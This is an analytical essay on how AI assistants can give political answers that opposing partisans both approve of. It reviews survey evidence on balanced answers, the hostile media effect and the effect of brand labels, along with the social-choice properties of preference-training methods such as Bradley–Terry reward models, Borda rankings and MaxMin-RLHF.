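The balanced answer won almost equal approval from the two sides. It was on the Pareto frontier on 17 of the 20 issues and was the point of maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20. No other kind of answer was that point on more than three issues. Giving the sides equal space did not guarantee almost equal approval, because one side could have distrusted AI more or thought the answer put its case badly.

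On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech reached 0.70 with both. High scores from both sides were harder to get on abortion and healthcare. The scores for a single issue are less certain than the averages, because only about 90 people from each side judged each kind of answer on each issue. A score could easily be off by 0.05, so on some issues the kind of answer that came closest to equal approval may have done so by chance.

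Grok's default also had nearly equal averages, but in its case because opposite leans on different issues cancelled out. Its answers did better with the liberal side on some issues, such as abortion and a universal basic income, and with the conservative side on others, such as deportation and taxing the wealthy. A lean the other way on abortion would not make the deportation answers more acceptable to someone who cares about that issue. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other kind of answer did at least as well with both sides and better with at least one.

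GPT's default answers scored 0.12 higher with the liberal side than with the conservative side. When it followed the instructions for a balanced answer, conservative approval rose by 0.08 and liberal approval fell by only 0.03. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so the scores for default answers are out of date. The comparison between balanced and one-sided answers should stay valid longer because it depends less on the model.

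### What balance costs

An answer that argued for the reader's own side scored about 0.75, and the balanced answer scored about 0.06 less. The average drop was under 10% for both sides, and no more than 2% for the statement "This AI response is fair".

On six of the 20 issues, the liberal side gave its highest score to a default or balanced answer rather than to its own side's case. The conservative side did so on three.

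The loss was much larger on a few issues. Balance reduced approval by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to disapproval of including the other side at all. But the one-sided answers gave the reader's case about 150 words, while the balanced answers gave it one short paragraph, so readers may also have disliked how briefly their own side was covered. Testing balanced answers that make both cases at full length could separate these explanations.

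All kinds of answers did worse when the prompt was politically or emotionally charged, default answers most of all. A loaded question is hard to answer well because a reply will annoy one side or the other whether it accepts or challenges the premise. The raters were also reading somebody else's question, and the person angry enough to write it might be harder to please, at least with an answer that includes the other side.

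### Better than a coin toss

A developer could also treat the sides equally by using a coin toss to give each user one of the two one-sided answers. The conservative side would then average (0.74 + 0.47)/2 and the liberal side (0.48 + 0.75)/2, both about 0.61. Both sides do better with the balanced answer, which scores 0.68 and 0.69.

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib and colleagues model each group as giving the same low score to every answer except its favourite. If people judged answers that way, they would rate a compromise no higher than the other side's answer. In the PARETO data, however, the conservative side gave the liberal answer 0.47 and the balanced answer 0.68. When an answer includes both sides' cases, people give it most of the approval they withhold from the other side's case alone.

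Some participants could have hated the balanced answer despite the averages, but the study suggests that few did. Participants rated seven statements about each answer, including whether it was fair and whether they could trust the AI. The researchers counted an answer as liked if its average rating across the seven was at least 0.75, and as disliked if it was at most 0.25.

| | One-sided answers | Balanced answers |
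|---|---|---|
| Liked | 34% | 42% |
| In between | 52% | 54% |
| Disliked | 14% | 4% |

Participants received answers at random, so chance determined whether a one-sided answer matched the reader's own politics. Participants liked balanced answers more often than one-sided ones, and disliked them less than a third as often.

Abortion may be an exception. On average, the toss lowers each side's approval by about 18% compared with its approval of its own case, while the balanced answer on abortion lowered conservatives' approval by 26%. But if conservatives gave the argument for legal abortion an unusually low score, the toss would have lowered their approval by more than 18% on that issue, and the balanced answer might still have done better.

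### What a score of 0.68 means

An average score of 0.68 lies between "neither" and "agree", a little closer to "agree". It does not mean that 68% of people approved. The share who approved could be as low as 36%, if they all strongly agreed and everyone else chose "neither", or as high as 91%, if they all merely agreed and everyone else strongly disagreed. The true share is presumably somewhere in between. For an average of 0.60, which the best answer exceeded on every issue, the lowest possible share is 20%.

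Much therefore depends on how to interpret the people who choose "neither." They have not rejected the answer and may be willing to use an assistant that gives it, but they have not said that they accept it. Asking people directly whether an answer is acceptable would be more useful here than a finer scale of approval.

Participants agreed significantly less with the statements that they could trust the AI or would use it again than with most statements about the answers. People who approved of an answer were also more likely to trust the AI, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that their rule promotes trust. However, participants rated all the statements on one screen, just after reading a single answer. Their ratings show a first impression, but trust in an assistant also depends on its other answers.

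No rater saw two answers side by side. Someone who rates a balanced answer 0.75 might still pick the partisan one if offered both. The small average loss suggests that this preference would be weak, but people may notice differences in a direct comparison that they would miss when rating answers separately.

Stray and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They aimed for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates, and raised the pay from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. Most participants were women, but this probably matters little because approval hardly varied with sex, ethnicity or employment. A more serious concern is that people who dislike AI may avoid a study about it. The issue questions also grouped mild supporters of a policy with committed campaigners, so a side's average is weak evidence of how the people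 most likely to object in public would respond.

The study covered only questions of value, so it cannot show whether both sides would approve of an answer that contradicts one side's factual beliefs.

### The hostile media effect

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) is the classic study of the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them. In September 1982, Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, and Americans argued about how far Israel was responsible. The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of television news about the massacre and asked them to rate the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. Pro-Israeli students gave an average rating of 2.9, and pro-Arab students gave 6.7.

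This is partly because the two groups noticed or remembered different things. Pro-Israeli students said that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable and 16% favourable, while pro-Arab students said that 26% were unfavourable and 42% favourable. Each group also expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against its own side.

But the groups still disagreed about fairness after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for what each group had noticed. Someone who thinks nearly all the good arguments are on one side will see an even split as a distortion, even if she agrees that it was even. An assistant therefore cannot remove this objection by giving the two sides more equal space.

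Later experiments have found the same effect on other subjects. *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a master's thesis, combined 46 results from 23 studies. On average, the two sides' ratings of the same report were 0.67 standard deviations apart (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). Krismer tested whether journals had published only positive results and found no sign that they had. The thesis also included cases in which both sides see a tilt in the same direction but one side sees a stronger tilt. This pattern matches the American survey in which both parties saw a left lean in most companies' models and Republicans saw a stronger one.

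Something like the hostile media effect appears in the PARETO comments. Only about 150 ratings of balanced answers counted as dislikes. A language model sorted the written comments on these ratings and found complaints that the answer was one-sided or unbalanced in 45% of them, even though each answer gave the two sides paragraphs of equal length. Some complaints may have been justified, since one paragraph can argue better than another of the same length, but bad writing is unlikely to explain all of them.

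The hostile media effect is less of a problem for choosing an answer than for getting people to accept it. If both sides see a balanced answer as slightly hostile, both will rate it lower, but the gap between their ratings may stay small. The rule could then still pick the balanced answer, with lower approval, as in Stray's guess about the war in Gaza.

How strongly people feel about the subject also seems to matter. Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles about the 1980 presidential election after it was over. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias, and noted that the election was no longer an issue for most participants. They then looked for a conflict that people still felt strongly about. A meta-analysis of 34 studies later found a stronger effect among more involved people, but Krismer, who criticises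 its methods, found no significant difference between more and less involved groups.

Although some of the PARETO issues, such as deportation, are still contested, participants read short texts on randomly assigned topics, not reports of killings committed a few weeks earlier by people they saw as enemies or allies. The study therefore provides little evidence of how people would judge an assistant's answers during a war or in the last days of an election.

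The most committed users may also be the hardest to satisfy. In the Beirut study, the partisans who rated themselves most knowledgeable saw the most bias against their side. They may have had good reason, because someone who knows a subject well can list the facts a short report leaves out. If the same is true of assistants, complaints will come disproportionately from people regarded as experts, and they may influence users who would otherwise have found the answers fair.

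### Is it the text or the source?

If perceived bias depended only on the reader, rewriting an answer would not change how biased it seemed. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this with opinion headlines from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC. In their first experiment, a language model replaced emotive words with milder synonyms. This had no effect on how much 179 Republicans trusted the headlines, how far they thought the headlines told the whole story, or how willing they were to consider the views expressed.

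In the second experiment, the model reframed the issue instead of just changing words. This time conservatives rated the headlines higher on all three measures, and liberals did not react against the change. So at least some of the perceived bias came from the text, more from its framing than its vocabulary. If a developer replaced "fetus" with a more neutral word in an answer on abortion without reframing the answer, the change would probably do little to reduce perceived bias.

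Feroz and Kunst also asked six language models to simulate the participants. The models wrongly predicted that swapping words would work. Three of them also predicted that liberals would object to the reframed headlines, which did not happen. Stray and colleagues suggest using simulated respondents to test new answers without running another large survey. These errors support the advice from Stray and colleagues that developers should check the simulations against the existing survey results.

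People can see different biases in the same text depending on who they think produced it. Nieman Lab describes an experiment by a researcher named Reid in which people read a report of poll numbers that contained no opinions. Those who thought the numbers came from a Republican think tank saw the story as biased towards the Republican Rudy Giuliani, and those who thought they came from the other side saw the opposite bias. The more strongly people identified with their party, the more bias they saw.

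But a label does not always outweigh the content. Kaufhold (2024) showed 1,332 Americans partisan content and partisan news sources (Fox News and MSNBC). Partisans saw the other side's content as hostile, but not the outlets. If people judge assistants similarly, a company with a partisan reputation could still win over the other side with balanced answers.

In the experiment reported in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), readers saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones, but they trusted the humans more and had more positive attitudes towards them. Being an AI might therefore help a shared assistant seem fair, but the assistant also needs people to trust it. Any reputation for impartiality may also fade as people associate particular assistants with particular companies and politicians.

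### When people know who made the assistant

PARETO participants did not know which company's model had produced an answer, but ordinary users almost always do. *@Grok Is This True?* reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans who saw fact-checks from Grok or Perplexity. When the researchers revealed which model had done the checking, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. A model's name therefore seems to matter mainly when it already has political associations, as Grok's does through Elon Musk.

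A few sentences can lead people to associate an AI with the opposing party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind while staying truthful. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. Others also read about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

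The conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale among people who got no warning, and by 0.86 points among those who got the strongest warning. That warning reduced the effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also made people argue more and made them slightly less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. General trust in AI chatbots fell too, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation.

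A general warning that AI systems may be biased, which named no party, made no measurable difference. People seem to have reacted to the suggestion that ChatGPT sided with their political opponents, not just to a reminder to be careful.

The facts about Altman were true in both versions of the warning. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given money to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised their party. The warnings had similar effects on supporters of both parties. A campaigner could therefore turn either side against the same assistant without lying or criticising any of its answers.

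Still, most of ChatGPT's influence remained even with the strongest warning. The experiment also measured persuasion, not approval. ChatGPT openly argued against participants' beliefs, which gave them a reason to resist. A balanced answer would not give them that reason, so the same warning could have a smaller effect on whether they approve of it.

In experiments by He and colleagues, a fact-checking chatbot's politics made little difference to how much people changed their trust in headlines, which is another reason not to exaggerate the effect of labels. The political cues were hard to miss, since the chatbot's citations carried blue badges for left-leaning sources and red badges for right-leaning ones. Readers may care less about who supplies evidence on a particular claim because such evidence is easier to check than an answer about abortion.

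AI companies' reputations are becoming more partisan, but a company isn't always more popular with the side that prefers its model's answers. A poll reported by Axios (2026) found that OpenAI's reputation score was only one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but 12 points higher by May 2026. Yet in the PARETO study, GPT's default answers were the most popular with the liberal side and among the least popular with the conservative side. Anthropic's partisan gap was only one point, even after a public dispute with the Trump administration. Reputation scores reflect many things besides political answers, such as worries about jobs and data centres.

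A partisan reputation would also affect which answer the equal-approval rule selects. Suppose naming the company lowered conservative approval of every answer by 0.08 and left liberal approval unchanged. The balanced answer would then score 0.60 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, so the rule would require a more conservative answer. If approval changes steadily between the balanced answer and the one arguing for the conservative side, the scores become equal at 0.62. The text would lean right to offset distrust of the company, lowering liberal approval by 0.07 to raise conservative approval by 0.02.

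A developer can avoid this by collecting ratings without naming the company, as Stray and colleagues did. The rule then depends only on the text, but the scores no longer show how people would react to the product. Measuring approval with and without the name would show how much better answers could reduce the remaining resistance. The PARETO prompts and answers are public, so other researchers could repeat the survey with the company's name on some of the answers, and again during an election campaign.

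## What ordinary preference training does when raters disagree

Under maximum equal approval, a developer keeps a separate score for each side, but ordinary preference training combines all raters' choices into a single score per answer, usually without recording who made them. If supporters and opponents of legal abortion both rate answers, the training method settles their disagreement by a rule that the developer may never have consciously chosen. A 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues explains the rule and how it can go wrong.

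### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to train a reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices. If answers *a* and *b* have scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the probability that a rater prefers *a* is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training works backwards from the raters' choices to the scores that make those choices most likely. It does so by minimising a loss, which for each comparison is

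log(1 + e^−(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(other answer)))

This comes to 0.13 if the preferred answer is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2.

The formula suits raters who are all judging the same quality and sometimes make mistakes, as when people compare two summaries for accuracy. Supporters of legal abortion who prefer the case for it have not made a mistake, and neither have opponents who prefer the case against it. But the formula treats a 55–45 split between the two groups as a sign that the two answers are almost equally good.

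### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, ordinary preference training ranks answers by Borda count, given enough comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of beating another answer when a random rater compares the two. Awarding points for each place on a ballot gives the same ranking.

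Suppose raters choose an answer in 60% of its comparisons, but the current scores predict 55%. Raising the answer's score slightly would reduce the loss, because the slope of the loss depends on the predicted win rate minus the actual one. So when the loss is as low as possible, the predicted and actual win rates are equal for every answer. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

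*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that adjusts the assistant without a separate reward model, produces the same ranking.

### Three answers and a near copy

Suppose answer L argues for legal abortion, R argues against it, and C gives both cases. 55% of raters rank them L, C, R, and 45% rank them R, C, L. The table shows the sum of each answer's chances of beating the others, first for these three answers and then with a fourth, either R2 or C2. R2 is a near copy of R, and C2 is a near copy of C. Every rater ranks each copy just below its original.

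| Answers compared | L | C | R | Near copy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, C and R | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | – | L |
| L, C, R and R2 | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.90 | 0.90 | R |
| L, C, R and C2 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.35 | 1.00 | C |

Among the three answers, L has the highest Borda score and wins a majority against each of the other two. Everyone may find C acceptable, but nobody has asked them whether they do.

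L has a small lead, with Bradley–Terry scores of about 0.13 for L, 0 for C and −0.13 for R. The next stage of training can magnify this lead. The developer trains the assistant to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*k* × score), where *k* is larger if the penalty is weaker, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the three answers start out equally likely, L's share rises to 38% when *k* is 1 and to 93% when *k* is 20, even though L is the favourite of only 55% of raters.

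Adding R2 makes R the winner, although nobody has changed their mind about L, C or R. Everyone, including supporters of legal abortion, prefers R to its copy R2, so R gains a full point, while L and C gain only 0.55 each. Adding C2 helps the balanced answer in the same way. With the same raters, any of the three answers can win, depending on which answers are compared.

These reversals happen only if raters notice that the copy is worse. If they could not tell R from R2 and chose at random, each would score 1.40 and L would still win. But Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that copies can distort the scores even when raters are almost indifferent between them. In their example, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the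 highest average score until the researchers added near copies, after which descriptions about art did.

They propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, so that a group of near copies counts about as much as one answer. This works if raters choose almost at random between copies. But if everyone reliably picks R over R2, and the two share R's original weight, R still narrowly beats L, averaging 0.55 to L's 0.53. The developer also has to decide which answers are similar. A program might treat two answers as near copies because they differ only in saying "fetus" or "unborn child", though that difference matters a great deal to some readers.

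The choice of answers to compare can affect the result even when none are copies. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about two answers, and a third answer rarely appears. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, and collecting more comparisons would not prevent this. Developers usually have a language model write the answers that raters compare, so the model's tendencies also affect the result. If it produces many versions of the argument for one side, training may favour or penalise that argument for reasons unrelated to what raters think of it.

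### What representative raters would fix

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. These customers have little use for information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The poorer students who need the information lose far more than the others gain.

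Political raters can be unrepresentative in the same way. In the three-answer example, L's score is twice the share of raters who support legal abortion, and R's is twice the share who oppose it. If 55% of the public opposed legal abortion but 55% of the raters supported it, training would favour L, although the same rule applied to the public would favour R. Recruiting more opponents, or giving their choices more weight, would correct this.

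But better recruitment would not make the balanced answer win. If the raters were split evenly between the two sides, L, C and R would all score 1.00. Adding R2, a near copy of R, would then raise R to 2.00 points and L and C to only 1.50 each. The method itself is sensitive to near copies and gives a majority an advantage.

Some developers have several raters judge each comparison and train only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda with a rule that ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote. L would then win with or without R2, because a majority prefers it to every other answer. But the training data would be the same whether 55% or 99% of raters preferred L, and would omit the minority's preferences.

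Borda often favors compromise more than majority rule does. Suppose the 45% who oppose legal abortion like the balanced answer best and rank the three answers C, R, L. C then scores 1.45, L 1.10 and R 0.45, so C wins even though 55% of raters prefer L to it. This is plausible, since on several issues in the PARETO study one side gave its highest score to a balanced or default answer. Opponents who prefer R could also get C instead of L by pretending to like C best. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this kind of incentive to misreport.

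Shirali and colleagues consider this tendency to favour compromise replies a fault. They want the reply with the highest average satisfaction, and one that nobody loves does badly by that standard. They used a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase, and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party would favour each reply. Borda ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Favouring such a reply could be an advantage for an assistant meant to be acceptable to opposing factions. But the tendency is unreliable, because changing how often each reply appeared in the comparisons also changed which came first.

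### When an answer everyone prefers gets a lower score

So far, the reward model could give each answer any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They proved that the usual training can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the lower-scored answer. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses.

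Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem with an example that needs only one rater. In a version of it with two features, detail and balance, the rater values each unit of detail at 0.5 and each unit of balance at 1. The reward model assigns its own weights to the two features, and the squares of those weights must add up to 1.

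| Answer | Detail | Balance | Value to the rater | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers the third answer to the second, but the reward model scores the third lower. The first answer differs from the other two mainly in detail, and the model reduces the loss most by being confident about the two comparisons that involve the first answer. It therefore puts almost all its weight on detail. The second and third answers are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the loss.

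Without a limit on the weights, the model could give more weight to both features and get every comparison right. But disagreement between raters creates a similar limit. Larger weights make the model more confident about disputed comparisons, where some raters will have chosen the answer it ranks lower. Disagreement about some answers can therefore lead the model to rank other answers incorrectly, even when all the raters agree on them.

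Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can still happen with more flexible reward models, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a simple neural network with any fixed width above one and limits on the size of its parameters. For models that use a weighted sum, they found that unanimous preferences prevail, under suitable assumptions, if the compared answers differ in every direction equally often and always by the same amount. Real data will not meet this condition, but developers could choose or reweight comparisons to come closer.

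People on opposite sides of the abortion debate will rarely all agree on which answer is better, though both sides might prefer an answer without an invented statistic to the same answer with one. These theorems show that training can get such a case wrong, but they don't show that it often does. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the usual way of training such models.

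### What one comparison per person cannot show

A developer who wants both sides to accept an answer needs to know whether people are indifferent to it or sharply divided, and cannot tell from one comparison per person. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between answers for and against legal abortion, and chooses at random. In a second population, half the people always choose the answer for it and half always choose the answer against it. In both populations, each kind of answer wins half the comparisons.

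Asking each person to compare two different pairs of answers shows the difference:

| A person's two choices | Indifferent population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| For legal abortion both times | 25% | 50% |
| Against it both times | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. With one comparison per person, researchers cannot learn how widely people's views of an answer are spread, but with two they can learn the whole distribution of preferences. The proof assumes that a person's liking for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, that researchers can sample many people, and that they can find pairs of answers that differ in any way they choose. A single comparison is also enough if people respond only when they strongly prefer one answer. To use two comparisons per person,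 developers would have to record which choices came from the same person, and preference datasets typically lack this information.

Ge and colleagues also show that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average value, assuming everyone's preferences have the same overall strength. Procaccia and colleagues, who don't make that assumption, prove that no method can always recover average values from such data, even with two raters and two answers. The assumption is doubtful in politics, where one side may care much more about an issue than the other.

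Forcing raters to choose between two answers also hides ties. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether raters disagree in such data because they differ in lasting ways or because some had no preference but had to pick an answer. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by letting raters mark two answers as equally good.

### How much satisfaction training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly a method can serve people on average. Each person assigns each answer a value between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average value they could have had.

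The result depends on β, which measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. Someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time if β is 1 and over 99% of the time if β is 5. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

They prove that the distortion of Borda, and so of ordinary preference training in the ideal case, is at most the square of this number.

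| β | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent raters make the problem worse. When people often choose the answer they like less, the frequency of those choices is some evidence of how strong their preferences are. Someone who almost always picks the answer they prefer looks the same whether they prefer it slightly or strongly.

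Suppose β is 5, and 11.2% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. Each answer then wins half its comparisons, so the data give no reason to prefer A. But A's average value is 0.112, about two and a half times the 0.044 average for each other answer.

Choosing A in this example would delight a small minority and give everyone else nothing. That is a good result if the aim is the highest average, but a poor one if the aim is an answer that opposing factions accept. The level of distortion therefore does not determine whether opposing factions will accept an answer.

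Ordinary training can do much worse when the developer keeps the assistant close to the original model. Suppose raters mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer that the original model almost never writes. The scores for A and B depend mainly on how each does against the third answer, and may rank the two in the wrong order. But the assistant can rarely give the third answer without drifting too far from the original model, so it has to choose between A and B using those unreliable scores. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. They leave open how bad it can get when raters compare the same mix of answers that the model normally writes. They also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee.

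Using representative raters would not remove these losses, because the calculations already assume that the developer samples people at random from the population and has unlimited comparisons.

### Majority cycles

A reward model scores every answer on a single scale, so it cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Any set of scores will fail to match at least one of these majority preferences. Arrow's theorem is about the same kind of difficulty.

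Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, some set of scores agrees with every majority unless there are such circles. They also prove that with at least three raters, the chance of having no circles falls exponentially toward zero as the number of answers grows. The chance that one answer beats all the others shrinks more slowly. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers.

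These results assume that the raters' complete rankings are independent random draws from the same distribution, which gives every possible ranking some chance. Political preferences are more orderly. Where they follow a line, as Black assumed, majorities cannot form a circle if the number of raters is odd. A single circle among thousands of answers may also be harmless, because it may involve only answers no developer would choose.

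If raters split into two opposed camps of unequal size, and everyone in a camp ranks the answers the same way, the majority's preferences cannot run in a circle, because the larger camp wins every comparison. A reward model can then represent those preferences perfectly while giving its highest score to the answer that the smaller camp likes least.

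## Training methods designed for opposed groups

Researchers have proposed several ways to train an assistant so that the larger camp does not decide every answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three possible aims for such training:

- Each answer shows the range of reasonable views. A view counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
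- The assistant is steerable, which means it faithfully expresses a particular perspective on request.
- The assistant matches the spread of opinion, giving each answer as often as the members of some population would.

Showing the range of views is the only one of these approaches likely to produce a single answer that both sides accept. If 55% of the public supports legal abortion, an assistant that matches the spread of opinion will argue for it to 55% of the people who ask and against it to the other 45%. That is useful for simulating a survey, but in the PARETO data, choosing at random between the two one-sided answers would have received less approval from each side than the balanced answer did. Steerability lets campaigners on both sides get help, but it does not determine what the assistant tells someone who has not asked for a particular perspective.

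An assistant can have more than one aim, such as showing the range of views by default and arguing for one side on request. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, stresses that each aim needs its own kind of evidence. If an assistant changes its answer when asked to speak as an opponent of abortion, that does not show that opponents of abortion would recognise their view in the new answer.

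### Raising the worst-off group's reward

One way to protect a smaller group is to change how training combines the raters' choices. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of raters. Developers often do not know which group a rater belongs to, so the method infers it from her choices:

1. Start with one reward model for each group the developer expects to find.
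2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
5. Train the assistant in small steps. At each step, find the group whose average reward is currently lowest, and adjust the assistant to raise that group's reward.

In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These groups did not really oppose each other, though, since a review can easily be both.

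Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a larger model, with GPT-4 playing two groups of raters who had different preferences. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, an ordinary reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained assistant's answers beat the original model's, by each group's standards. The table shows the results for one pair of groups:

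| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF was trained on groups of equal size, so the first row is the fairer comparison. The test used only 50 prompts, so a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. However, MaxMin-RLHF also did better for both groups in the other two pairs tested.

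Applying the method to politics raises another problem, because comparisons only reveal how far apart a group's scores for different answers are. The two sides' reward models might score the earlier answers L (for legal abortion), C (both cases) and R (against it) like this:

| | L | C | R | Answer with the highest lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Opponents | −1 | 1 | 2 | C |
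| Supporters, with 3 added to every score | 5 | 4 | 2 | |
| Opponents, unchanged | −1 | 1 | 2 | R |

Adding 3 to all the supporters' scores doesn't change the choices their reward model predicts, but it makes the method favour the answer they like least. A developer therefore has to put the two sides' scores on a common scale, for instance by setting each side's average score for the original model's answers to zero. A different scale could favour a different answer. Approval ratings have a fixed scale, although people may use it differently. If the method used approval ratings instead of rewards, it would be close to maximum equal approval, because raising the lower of two approval scores as far as possible usually makes them equal.

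A small group may also provide too few comparisons to train a good reward model of its own. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) identifies this weakness in MaxMin-RLHF and addresses it by using everyone's data to learn what the groups' preferences have in common. Political groups could have this problem if people who distrust AI are reluctant to rate its answers. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also separates reward learning by group, and reports smaller gaps between groups in a controlled experiment. But serving groups with different preferences is easier than satisfying political opponents, and these experiments did not measure whether both sides of a political dispute approved of the same answers.

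Real political groups are also less uniform than simulated ones. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about which answers were toxic was only 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. So a separate reward model for each side would still average away a lot of disagreement within that side.

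Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings. The models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness. In another experiment, training on every rater's judgment reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's judgment. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, so neither result shows how liberals and conservatives would have judged them.

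### Nash learning and limits on harm

In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer trains a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, rather than to give each answer a single score. The assistant then competes against versions of itself and is rewarded for producing the preferred answer, until no alternative assistant could beat it more than half the time. Unless the developer also penalises drifting from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery, the rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend. When majority preferences form a circle, this rule divides its answers among the options in the circle instead of picking one arbitrarily.

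But a maximal lottery still always chooses an answer that beats each rival, even if only by a bare majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this an improvement on ordinary training, which sometimes favours a compromise instead. The compromise would probably be better for an assistant that both sides have to accept.

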